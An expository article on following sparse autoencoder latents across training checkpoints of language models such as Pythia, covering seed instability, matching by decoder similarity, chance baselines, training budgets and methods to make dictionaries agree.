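# Following sparse autoencoder features across training checkpoints

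## Sparse autoencoders, checkpoints and the problem of identity

Sparse autoencoders are small neural networks that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to break that activity into features a person can interpret. They are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. Researchers mostly apply them to finished models, but some apply them to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, to find out when a feature forms, how it changes and whether it later disappears. To do this, they must decide which feature in one checkpoint corresponds to which feature in the next. This is difficult because even two sparse autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint break its activity into different features.

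### Activations and checkpoints

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In a transformer, the usual design, each token has a vector (a list of numbers) that successive layers modify. The model's activations are the values computed inside the network while it processes a particular text. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same from one text to the next.

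*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added to it, and a layer can pass information to a later one only through this sum. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies two small models whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 numbers per token.

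Those numbers mean little individually because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior. Neurons inside the layers are somewhat better units, though many respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. This works as long as few of the properties are present at once.

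Training starts from random weights and changes them over many thousands of steps. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step, and anyone who has it can run text through the model as it was then and record the activations. Most developers publish only the final checkpoint. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the well-known open model families and found no public intermediate checkpoints for Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen 3, compared with roughly 1,450 for OLMo and 154 for Pythia.

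Most of this research uses the Pythia family of models, which was built for the purpose. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released sixteen models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size once on the Pile (a large collection of English text) and once on a deduplicated copy of it, for 143,000 steps of about two million tokens each. They saved the weights at the start and after every 1,000 steps, which gives 144 evenly spaced checkpoints. To cover early training more closely, they also saved ten checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. All the models were trained on their data in the same order, and the released tools can reconstruct the exact batch used at any step. A researcher who finds a change between two checkpoints can therefore look up the text the model was trained on in between.

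Few studies use all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model. *Start Making Sense(s)*, a 2025 study of attention, used all of them only for a 14-million-parameter model added to the suite later, and used 20 checkpoints of the other models. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses 32 per model. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues use seven in *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026). Between their checkpoints at steps 80,000 and 120,000, the model was trained on some 84 billion tokens, and a feature could change a lot in that time.

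### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rests on the assumption that each activation vector is, approximately, a sum of a few directions drawn from a long unknown list. Training the SAE is a way of estimating the list. Write *x* for an activation vector with *d* numbers. The encoder turns it into *n* activations, one for each unit of the SAE, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

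$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The function σ removes negative values and, in some versions, small ones. Each unit is a latent, identified by its index *i*. The vector $d_i$ that it adds to the reconstruction is its decoder direction, and the length of that vector is its decoder norm. The set of latents with their directions is a dictionary. A dictionary normally has many more latents than the space it describes has dimensions. Stecher and colleagues give their SAEs 64 latents for every dimension of the residual stream, or 49,152 latents for Pythia-160M, which has 768 dimensions.

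With so many directions available, accurate reconstruction alone would leave the answer wide open. The training objective therefore also has to keep the number of active latents small. The older method adds a penalty on the sum of the activations, known as an L1 penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty relative to it. Halving a latent's activations while doubling its decoder vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves that latent's contribution to the penalty. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder vector at one. Xu and colleagues describe another option, which is to multiply each activation in the penalty by the latent's decoder norm.

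As a side effect, the L1 penalty pulls every activation towards zero, including those that should be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this with TopK, an activation function that keeps the *k* largest activations for each token and sets the others to zero. The loss then needs no penalty term, and the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of active latents, whether it is a comma or a difficult technical term. With Stecher and colleagues' setting of *k* = 32, each token's vector is a sum of 32 of the 49,152 directions.

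Latents that never or almost never activate are called dead, and they can make up most of a dictionary. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents when they took no countermeasures, and 7% in their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents, when they did. The cutoff for counting a latent as dead is a convention. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens, while Stecher and colleagues count one as alive only if it is active on at least 0.5% of a sample of 20,000 token positions. A latent that activates once in a thousand tokens is therefore alive under the first rule but not the second. The choice of cutoff matters more when comparing checkpoints, because a latent whose activation rate drifts from 0.6% to 0.4% would be counted as lost under the second rule.

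### Latents and features

The literature often uses "feature" both for a unit of the SAE and for whatever the unit picks up in the model. Xu and colleagues, for example, write of "dead features" when they mean dead latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, separate the two, defining a latent as something the SAE has learned "rather than a feature of the data". A feature is a property represented in the model, such as "this text is base64 code". A latent is a unit in one dictionary that captures such a property, perhaps imperfectly. Tracking across checkpoints requires this distinction because a latent can appear or vanish while the feature is unchanged.

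A latent's index doesn't help in following a feature, because the order of the latents is arbitrary. If latents 512 and 9,000 in a trained SAE swap encoder rows, encoder biases and decoder columns, every reconstruction stays the same, since the decoder adds the same terms in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that shuffling all the latents makes the weights look entirely different but leaves the function unchanged. In an ordinary training run, the random starting weights strongly influence which latent ends up at index 512, so the latents at that index in two separately trained dictionaries may have nothing in common but the number.

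If order were the only difference, sorting would solve the problem. One would compare every latent in the first dictionary with every latent in the second, commonly by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions:

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert d'_j \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. In a shuffled copy of a dictionary, every latent would have a match with a similarity of exactly 1. Retrained dictionaries match much less closely. When Paulo and Belrose trained an SAE on Llama 3 8B from two random seeds, they found that only 30% of the latents were shared. They attribute the difference to the loss function, which has many local optima where training can settle.

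Leask and colleagues use an example to show how two different dictionaries can both be right. In it, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one per colour and one per shape, reconstructs a blue square with two active latents. A dictionary with nine latents, one per combination, needs only the "blue square" latent. Both reconstruct perfectly, but the sparsity objective favours the second once the dictionary has room for nine latents. If a researcher found the first dictionary at one checkpoint and the second at the next, a naive count would show six features disappearing and nine appearing, even though the model had not changed.

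### Splitting and absorption

Two kinds of rearrangement are common enough to have names. In splitting, the inputs that one latent responds to are divided among several more specific latents. Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64 strings in a dictionary of 512 latents. In a dictionary of 4,096, three latents together covered the same strings. One responded more to letters, another more to digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary ASCII text. Larger dictionaries had many more. The latents don't form a simple branching tree, because they can both split and merge from one dictionary size to the next.

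Absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a latent in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B model that seemed to detect tokens starting with S. It did so fairly well, scoring 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Yet it did not activate on the token "short", where a latent specific to that word was active. Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent before switching it off. So the model still represented the initial S, but the SAE had absorbed that information into the "short" latent.

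Absorption results from the pressure for sparsity when one feature implies another. The token "short" always starts with S, so a dictionary that represented both features separately would need two active latents for it. Suppose the two features are orthogonal unit vectors, each present at strength 1, as in the toy model that Chanin and colleagues built. Two separate latents would have activations that add up to 2. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two vectors reconstructs the same point with an activation of √2, about 1.41. If the general "starts with S" latent switches off on "short", the reconstruction is equally good and the L1 penalty is lower. Chanin and colleagues' toy SAE learned this arrangement in training, and they found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, hundreds in all. In a TopK SAE, the benefit is that one of the *k* active latents is freed for another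 feature.

Either rearrangement can look like a change in the model. If a later dictionary splits a latent that an earlier one kept whole, the general feature seems to disappear and more specific ones seem to appear. If the later dictionary absorbs "starts with S" into latents for a few common words, the general latent becomes less active, and its similarity to the earlier version may fall below the researcher's threshold for a match.

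### Two things change at once

Bricken and colleagues faced this ambiguity when they compared dictionaries from two transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Many latents had close counterparts. They suggested that the others might have lacked counterparts because the dictionaries had split the same features differently or because the models had learned different features. Their comparison could not distinguish between these explanations because both the model and the dictionary had changed. The same problem arises when a researcher compares two checkpoints using a fresh dictionary for each.

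| | Same dictionary | Dictionary retrained |
|---|---|---|
| **Same checkpoint** | Nothing differs. | Any mismatch comes from dictionary training alone. This is the no-change baseline. |
| **Different checkpoint** | Differences come from the model, but the dictionary was fitted to other activations and can miss what is new. | Differences come from the model, from dictionary training, or from both. |

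Training one dictionary and applying it to every checkpoint, as in the lower left cell, misses some changes in the model. A dictionary fitted at step 10,000 has no latent for a feature that forms at step 50,000, so it cannot detect that the feature has formed. It also understates the strength of a feature whose direction has changed since step 10,000. Researchers therefore refit the dictionary at later checkpoints, which puts them in the lower right cell.

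The upper right cell shows how much mismatch to expect when the model has not changed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of latents have no match from one checkpoint to the next, and that 35% have no match between two dictionaries trained on a single frozen checkpoint. Most of the apparent turnover would then be expected even if the model had not changed. This baseline is only a rate, so it cannot identify which unmatched latents reflect real births and deaths, and it applies only to dictionaries of the same size and the same amount of training. A birth or death is best called apparent until someone has ruled out the dictionary as its cause.

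### Three ways to carry identity forward

Researchers have tried three ways of linking latents across checkpoints. The most direct is to train a separate SAE at each checkpoint and match the latents by a similarity score. The score may be the cosine similarity of decoder directions or, as in the work of Stecher and colleagues, activation correlation, which compares how strongly two latents respond across the same tokens. Researchers trace a latent's lineage through a chain of these matches, so the number of births and deaths they count depends partly on the threshold they set for a match.

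In a warm start, the SAE for each checkpoint begins training from the final weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE. Xu and colleagues do this in their method SAE-Track and follow latents by index, so latent 512 in one SAE is treated as the same latent as 512 in the next. This match is based on inherited weights, so a latent keeps its number even if it comes to respond to something else.

A crosscoder replaces separate dictionaries with a single set of latent activations shared by all the checkpoints, and each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder. Each latent therefore keeps its identity across checkpoints by construction, and its decoder norm at each checkpoint indicates how much it contributes there. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trains crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints, while *Learning to Read Out* fits one dictionary to all 32 of its checkpoints, using the models'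 output weights in place of activations. Sharing latents across checkpoints doesn't establish whether a latent that is strong at one checkpoint and weak at another reflects a change in the model.

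## One frozen model, several random seeds

To measure the no-change baseline, a researcher trains two SAEs on one checkpoint and changes only the random seed, which determines the SAEs' starting weights. Several groups have run this experiment on finished models, mostly to learn whether SAEs converge on a fixed list of features. The share of latents with no match in the other SAE ranged from under 10% to over 98%, depending on the kind of SAE and how the groups trained it.

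### Matching two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose trained their main pair of SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. (An MLP, or feedforward network, is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately.) Each SAE had 32,768 latents, and both were trained with the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order.

Paulo and Belrose paired the latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions, which determine what a latent responds to, and once on the decoder directions. They call a latent shared if both runs give it the same partner and the cosine similarity is at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents.

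A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows angles as wide as about 46 degrees, but the latents fell into two fairly distinct groups. The average similarity was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder pairings agreed on a partner and 0.33 where they disagreed. Descriptions written by a language model also suggest that the threshold is sensible. In a pair with a similarity of 0.97, both latents responded to adverbs of frequency such as "often", and in a pair at 0.75, both responded to percent signs. In a pair at 0.44, one latent responded to abbreviations in legal citations and the other to punctuation marks.

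Latents without a match, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, can still be easy to interpret. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given only this description predicted where the latent would be active with a score of 0.865 out of 1, yet the latent's similarity to its assigned partner was 0.10. If this latent had appeared in the dictionary for a later checkpoint, it would have looked like a newly learned feature, and its clear meaning would have made that mistake more convincing.

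Training more SAEs produces matches for some of the orphan latents. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more on the same data, for a total of nine, and about 35% of the latents in a dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. That share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero.

The overlap shrank when the SAE had more latents or when more of them could be active at once, and it grew with longer training. The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B comes from a dictionary with 131,000 latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs seem to diverge as they get larger.

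Many studies summarise the agreement between two dictionaries with a simpler score, the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS). For each latent in the first dictionary, one takes the highest cosine similarity with any latent in the second, and then averages:

$$\text{MMCS}(D, D') = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \cos(d_i, d'_j)$$

MMCS allows several latents in one dictionary to have the same nearest neighbour in the other, which the Hungarian algorithm forbids. Paulo and Belrose found that this makes little difference in practice, because the algorithm pairs most latents with their nearest neighbours anyway. The more serious problem for tracking features is that MMCS is an average, so a score of 0.6 could mean that every latent has a mediocre counterpart, or that half have excellent ones and the rest have almost none.

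### How often a latent reappears

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, replaced the single score with one for each latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 (a language model that OpenAI released in 2019) at layer 7. The SAEs had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token, and differed only in their starting weights. Taking one SAE as the reference, the researchers counted how many of the other *N* = 95 contained a latent with a similar decoder direction. The reappearance probability of latent *i* is that count divided by *N*:

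$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{ \max_j \cos\left(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\right) \geq 0.7 \right\}$$

The term in the sum is 1 if dictionary *k* contains a match and 0 otherwise. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Many latents reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and relatively few were in between.

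The average probability was about 0.75, so two of these dictionaries would share about three quarters of their latents. This is far above the 42% that Paulo and Belrose measured on Pythia-160M. The matching rule here is looser because it ignores the encoder, but the two studies also differ in model, part of the network and dictionary size, so neither number can serve as a general baseline.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents activate more often than unstable ones, on an average of 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18%, and matter more to the reconstruction. They switched off random sets of each kind, taking four times as many unstable latents to make up for their weaker and rarer activity. Removing the stable latents reduced reconstruction accuracy substantially, while removing the unstable ones barely reduced it. The result was similar when they fed the altered reconstructions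 back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token.

The two groups also respond to different kinds of text. Among latents with reasonably accurate descriptions, 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones had the word "substring" in their descriptions, while 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones had "phrase". A typical unstable latent responds to words that begin with "Tro", while a typical stable one responds to the phrase "no longer" and similar negations. GPT-5 identified a latent's group correctly 88% of the time using only the descriptions.

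How often a latent activates doesn't perfectly predict whether it is shared across seeds. In Paulo and Belrose's nine dictionaries, the latents that activated most often were shared by all of them and the rarest by none, but many orphans were more active on average than the shared latents. Discarding rare latents therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest are reproducible.

This uneven stability affects how many lineages survive, and which ones. If every latent had a 75% chance of finding a match at each step, only about 18% of chains would survive the six steps through seven dictionaries trained on the same frozen model. But if half the latents had at least a 95% chance at each step, as in the GPT-2 dictionaries, more than a third of all chains would survive from that half alone. The survivors would be mostly common latents that respond to phrases and meanings. A study that follows only long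 lineages would therefore find few latents for word fragments, regardless of how the model processed them.

Stability also varied with dictionary size, but the direction depended on the layer. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 6% of latents were unstable in a dictionary of 16,384, 10% in one of 32,768 and 47% in one of 65,536. At layer 4 the share fell from 14% to 11% to 5%. The dictionaries that Stecher and colleagues trained on checkpoints of a model of the same size have 49,152 latents, which is between the two larger sizes, where the choice of layer makes the most difference.

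### A subspace without fixed directions

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many of the latents that fail to reappear are different descriptions of the same region of activation space, rather than noise. For comparison, one surveyor might record positions on a map as distances north and east, while another uses a different pair of axes. Both can describe every position, even if none of their axes match. In the same way, two SAEs might cover the same subspace (a flat region, such as a plane, inside the larger space) with different sets of directions.

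To test whether this could produce unstable latents, the researchers built artificial data with known features. They drew 100 feature directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty could point anywhere in the space, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight of these directions. They then trained TopK SAEs with several random seeds on this data.

The SAEs recovered the eighty unrestricted directions almost perfectly, and the corresponding latents reappeared in nearly every run. Latents for the twenty directions in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly. The subspace these latents spanned was still more similar across runs than expected by chance, so the SAEs had found the right subspace but not the right directions within it.

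The data still contained information about the individual directions. Gerasimov and colleagues took the examples on which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted the well-recovered features and clustered the remainder. The cluster centres were closer to the true directions than the SAE's latents were. The method required knowing in advance how many directions to look for, which nobody knows for a language model.

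The evidence for the same mechanism is weaker in GPT-2. The decoder directions of unstable latents concentrate in fewer dimensions than those of stable ones, and the main dimensions found with one seed describe the unstable latents of another seed well. But by the researchers' measure, the unstable latents still spread over 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for stable latents. This is a much larger share of the space than a plane occupies in 32 dimensions, and two runs can more easily agree on such a large region. Gerasimov and colleagues present the artificial case as a mechanism that can produce unstable latents, without claiming that it produces all of them.

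If the explanation is right for even some latents, a latent at one checkpoint may have no match at the next even though its direction still lies within the span of several new latents. A researcher could check for this before concluding that the model has lost anything.

Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated their measurements on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. Most of the stable latents disappeared, leaving mostly unstable ones, although language models could still write accurate descriptions for many of these. A Pythia checkpoint at step 0 also has random, untrained weights. Matches are therefore likely to be scarce among the earliest checkpoints, even between dictionaries for the same checkpoint, and a baseline measured on the finished model would be too low for them. A rise in the match rate during early training could mean that features have stopped changing, or only that the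 activations now have enough structure for two SAEs to learn matching latents.

### TopK and L1 penalties

Paulo and Belrose compared several kinds of SAE on GPT-2 and found that those trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. This helps reconcile their results with earlier studies of GPT-2, which used L1 penalties and smaller dictionaries and reported that more than 90% of latents were shared.

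Gerasimov and colleagues found similar results on GPT-2, and their measurements also show the tradeoff that comes with the extra stability. The table gives their results for dictionaries of 16,384 latents with about 60 active per token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. BatchTopK works like TopK but sets the number of active latents for a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more than others. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

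| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |

The L1 dictionary has almost no unstable latents, but it leaves about 17% of the variation unexplained, compared with 11% for TopK. This might be a good trade for a study of checkpoints, but the unexplained part may contain some of the features the study is meant to date.

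Studies disagree about whether L1 is more stable than TopK. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found TopK more consistent in the settings they chose. They argue that researchers should make consistency across runs an explicit goal, and propose a score for it that approaches 1 as two dictionaries converge. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, discuss the conflict without settling it, but report Paulo and Belrose's suggestion that dead latents may explain part of it. That is plausible, since a latent that never activates gets little training, and there is no reason to expect it to end up near a counterpart in the other dictionary. The overlap therefore depends on how many dead latents a dictionary has and whether they are counted.

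Brzozowski and Chung also point out that "independent runs" can mean different things. Some studies vary the starting weights and keep the data order fixed, while others vary the data order and keep the starting weights fixed. Shared starting weights can create agreement by themselves, so anyone who measures a baseline for separately trained dictionaries has to vary them.

### Similarity expected by chance

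With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, even a random direction will have a somewhat similar nearest neighbour. The degree of similarity depends on the number of candidates and dimensions.

Take one fixed direction and one random direction in a space of *d* dimensions. Their cosine similarity is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For large *d*, it follows a bell curve closely. The largest of *N* draws from a bell curve is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations above the average, so the best cosine among *N* random directions is roughly

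$$c_{\text{chance}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}}$$

For a dictionary of 32,768 latents in 1,024 dimensions, the formula gives 0.14. It slightly overestimates the chance level, which a more careful calculation puts at 0.13. The number of latents has little effect because it enters through a logarithm, so doubling the dictionary raises the chance level by less than 0.005. The number of dimensions has a much larger effect. The formula gives 0.16 for 768 dimensions, as in Pythia-160M, and 0.40 for 128.

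*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, 2026) derives a more exact version of this baseline, which came within 0.03% of the values measured on random dictionaries. Dividing an MMCS score by the baseline shows how far the agreement exceeds chance. In 1,024 dimensions, for example, an MMCS of 0.2 is only about one and a half times the score expected for two random dictionaries.

Random directions would essentially never pass the 0.7 threshold, which in 1,024 dimensions is more than 22 standard deviations above zero. Lower thresholds are more doubtful, mainly because above-chance similarity shows only that two directions are related, which isn't enough to count them as a match for tracking. The legal-citation latent and the punctuation latent had a similarity of 0.44, several times the chance level, but responded to different things.

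The formula also assumes that the directions spread evenly over the whole space. Real ones may not, so the formula is best treated as a minimum for the chance level. Brzozowski and Chung grouped activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160M into clusters and compared the cluster centres. The average similarity between two centres was 0.36, but it fell to 0.002 when they first subtracted the mean activation. The centres had seemed similar because the activations all lie to one side of the origin. These were cluster centres and not SAE latents, but any dictionary whose directions contain the mean will have inflated similarities. The chance level also rises if the directions use only some of the dimensions. If they filled just 100 of the 1,024, the best chance match would be around 0.4.

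### Reconstruction converges first

Liu's results show that matching latents between seeds can require training SAEs long after their reconstruction error stops falling, which is when researchers usually stop. In a small transformer that performs arithmetic modulo 113, the SAEs' reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when agreement between seeds was no better than chance. For TopK SAEs, MMCS kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73, 2.44 times the chance level.

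Liu found the same separation in Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters. At layer 21 of the largest model, dictionaries of very different sizes all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the chance level, given enough training. Chance is a little over 0.1 in that model's 1,024 dimensions, so the average best match was roughly 0.5. The larger dictionaries had seemed inherently less stable only because they needed more training.

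More training doesn't remove the problem entirely. Gerasimov and colleagues trained GPT-2 SAEs on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell quickly, then levelled off at around 8%. The share of stable latents was still growing at 10 billion tokens, but more and more slowly.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, noticed that an SAE's loss levels off while its decoder directions are still close to their random starting values. To see how little the directions need to move, they trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. These SAEs lost only about 6% of their explained variance. If latents that have barely left their random starting points can reconstruct almost as well as fully trained ones, the loss does little to push two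 SAEs with different starting points toward the same directions.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs that reconstruct activations recover the features behind them. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features far more common than others. All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three types recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. When they made all the features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others still recovered almost none. These results count against the view that TopK is the less reliable method, and suggest that reliability depends on the data as well as the SAE.

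Liu describes how resampling dead latents, which means giving them new weights partway through training, can also inflate MMCS temporarily. In the arithmetic model, resampling raised MMCS to 0.888 at epoch 10, higher than ordinary training eventually reached. MMCS then fell below the score of SAEs trained without resampling. A likely cause is that researchers often point resampled latents at inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. Two SAEs trained on the same data tend to reconstruct the same inputs badly, so many of their latents would point the same way for a while. Stopping both runs at epoch 10 would have given a high baseline that didn't reflect what the SAEs had learned.

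*Null-Calibrated Evaluation* goes further and recommends reporting several measurements together.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* covers SAEs trained with little computing power. Their reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity of their decoder directions was still within 1.5% of chance. Longer training brought the decoder directions closer together, but the latents' activations on new text were slower to match, so two latents can pass a test of directional similarity before they respond to the same tokens.

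### Short budgets at each checkpoint

A study of 20 checkpoints needs 20 dictionaries, so there is a strong temptation to train each one briefly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured what this does to the latents. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens from the same frozen model. Their test for a shared latent was the one that Paulo and Belrose use, with the threshold set at either 0.5 or 0.7. These are the results for layer 6 of Pythia-160M:

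| Training tokens | BatchTopK, shared at 0.5 | BatchTopK, shared at 0.7 | L1, shared at 0.5 | L1, shared at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 7.8% | 1.7% | 29.8% | 23.5% |
| 25 million | 28.8% | 8.4% | 38.0% | 29.1% |
| 50 million | 38.1% | 14.9% | 42.5% | 32.2% |

Reconstruction quality barely reflected this. On Gemma 2 2B, the share for BatchTopK rose from 2% to 29% over the same range, yet even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did. The true overlap may be even lower, because the runs appear to have shared their starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latents have the same index in both dictionaries.

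Suppose a researcher divides a billion SAE training tokens among 20 checkpoints, so that each dictionary gets 50 million. With the BatchTopK settings in the table, about 85% of a dictionary's latents would have no match in a well-trained dictionary for the same checkpoint. Ghosh and colleagues didn't compare two short runs with each other, but there is little reason to expect them to agree much better. A real change affecting 5% of the features would be very hard to distinguish from these mismatches. With five dictionaries trained on 200 million tokens each, the researcher could date changes less precisely but could more easily tell whether they had happened.

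Short runs don't always do this badly. Brzozowski and Chung also trained TopK SAEs on layer 6 of Pythia-160M, from different starting weights, and after 50 million tokens the average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was about 0.83. They compared only decoder directions, which is an easier test, but the difference is still large for the same layer, model and number of tokens. A published baseline is therefore a poor substitute for training a second dictionary with one's own settings.

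### Attempts to make dictionaries agree

If dictionaries disagree because the training objective leaves too much open, adding a constraint might help. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of live latents that passed the strict test across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also killed about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 with 40 active latents per token. The number of shared latents therefore rose from fewer than 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller gain than the rise in percentage. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would have learned similar features, but they didn't train one.

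Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the latents of several independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary one and explained almost as much variance. The drawback for a study of checkpoints is that every checkpoint would require training several SAEs.

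Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, need only one. In an ordinary SAE, nothing forces the direction that a latent detects to resemble the direction that it writes. They found that in many latents the two are nearly unrelated, and that such latents tend to be the ones that other dictionaries lack. Aligned training fixes the inner product of each latent's encoder row $e_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ at 1. It does this by training a free vector $a_i$ and computing the encoder row from it:

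$$e_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\, d_i$$

Taking the inner product of both sides with $d_i$ gives 1, whatever $a_i$ is. The encoder can differ from the decoder only in directions perpendicular to it. This leaves gradient descent fewer ways to reach equally good solutions from different starting points.

Brzozowski and Chung tested stability on Gemma 2 2B, with TopK dictionaries of about 65,000 latents and 20 active per token. They plotted, over the course of training, the average distance from each latent to its nearest neighbour in a second dictionary. Aligned SAEs had a smaller distance throughout, and the gap opened early and widened. The method also reduced dead latents to nearly zero, from about 20% in ordinary L1 dictionaries of 4,096 latents, and reconstruction improved in most of their tests. The average distance doesn't show how many more latents would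 pass a threshold of 0.7, and that count determines how many apparent births and deaths a study of checkpoints would report.

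## Separate dictionaries matched by decoder direction

Rogan Inglis made an early attempt to match features across checkpoints in a four-week course project, *Sparse Features Through Time* (2024). Inglis trained SAEs on different checkpoints of Pythia-70M to see whether their features could be matched reliably, and hoped that tracking features this way would eventually help researchers judge how likely a model is to become deceptive during training.

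Inglis concluded that the matching works, and that simpler features form early in training and more complex ones later. This order fits the distributional simplicity bias hypothesis, which holds that networks learn simple statistical patterns in their data before complicated ones.

Inglis's summary of the project doesn't give the share of features matched or the threshold for a match, and without them, later evidence makes its word "reliably" hard to accept. Jedryszek and Crook's ordinary TopK SAEs for the same model shared under 2% of their live latents across seeds, even at the same checkpoint. Inglis may still have found many good matches, especially if the SAEs used an L1 penalty. But if two SAEs divide one subspace along different directions, as Gerasimov and colleagues propose, their latents have no one-to-one correspondence to find.

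The conclusion about simple and complex features is better supported, because seed dependence would, if anything, have biased the results against it. The lineages of word-fragment latents break more often, so a researcher who traced lineages back from the final checkpoint would date these simple features too late.

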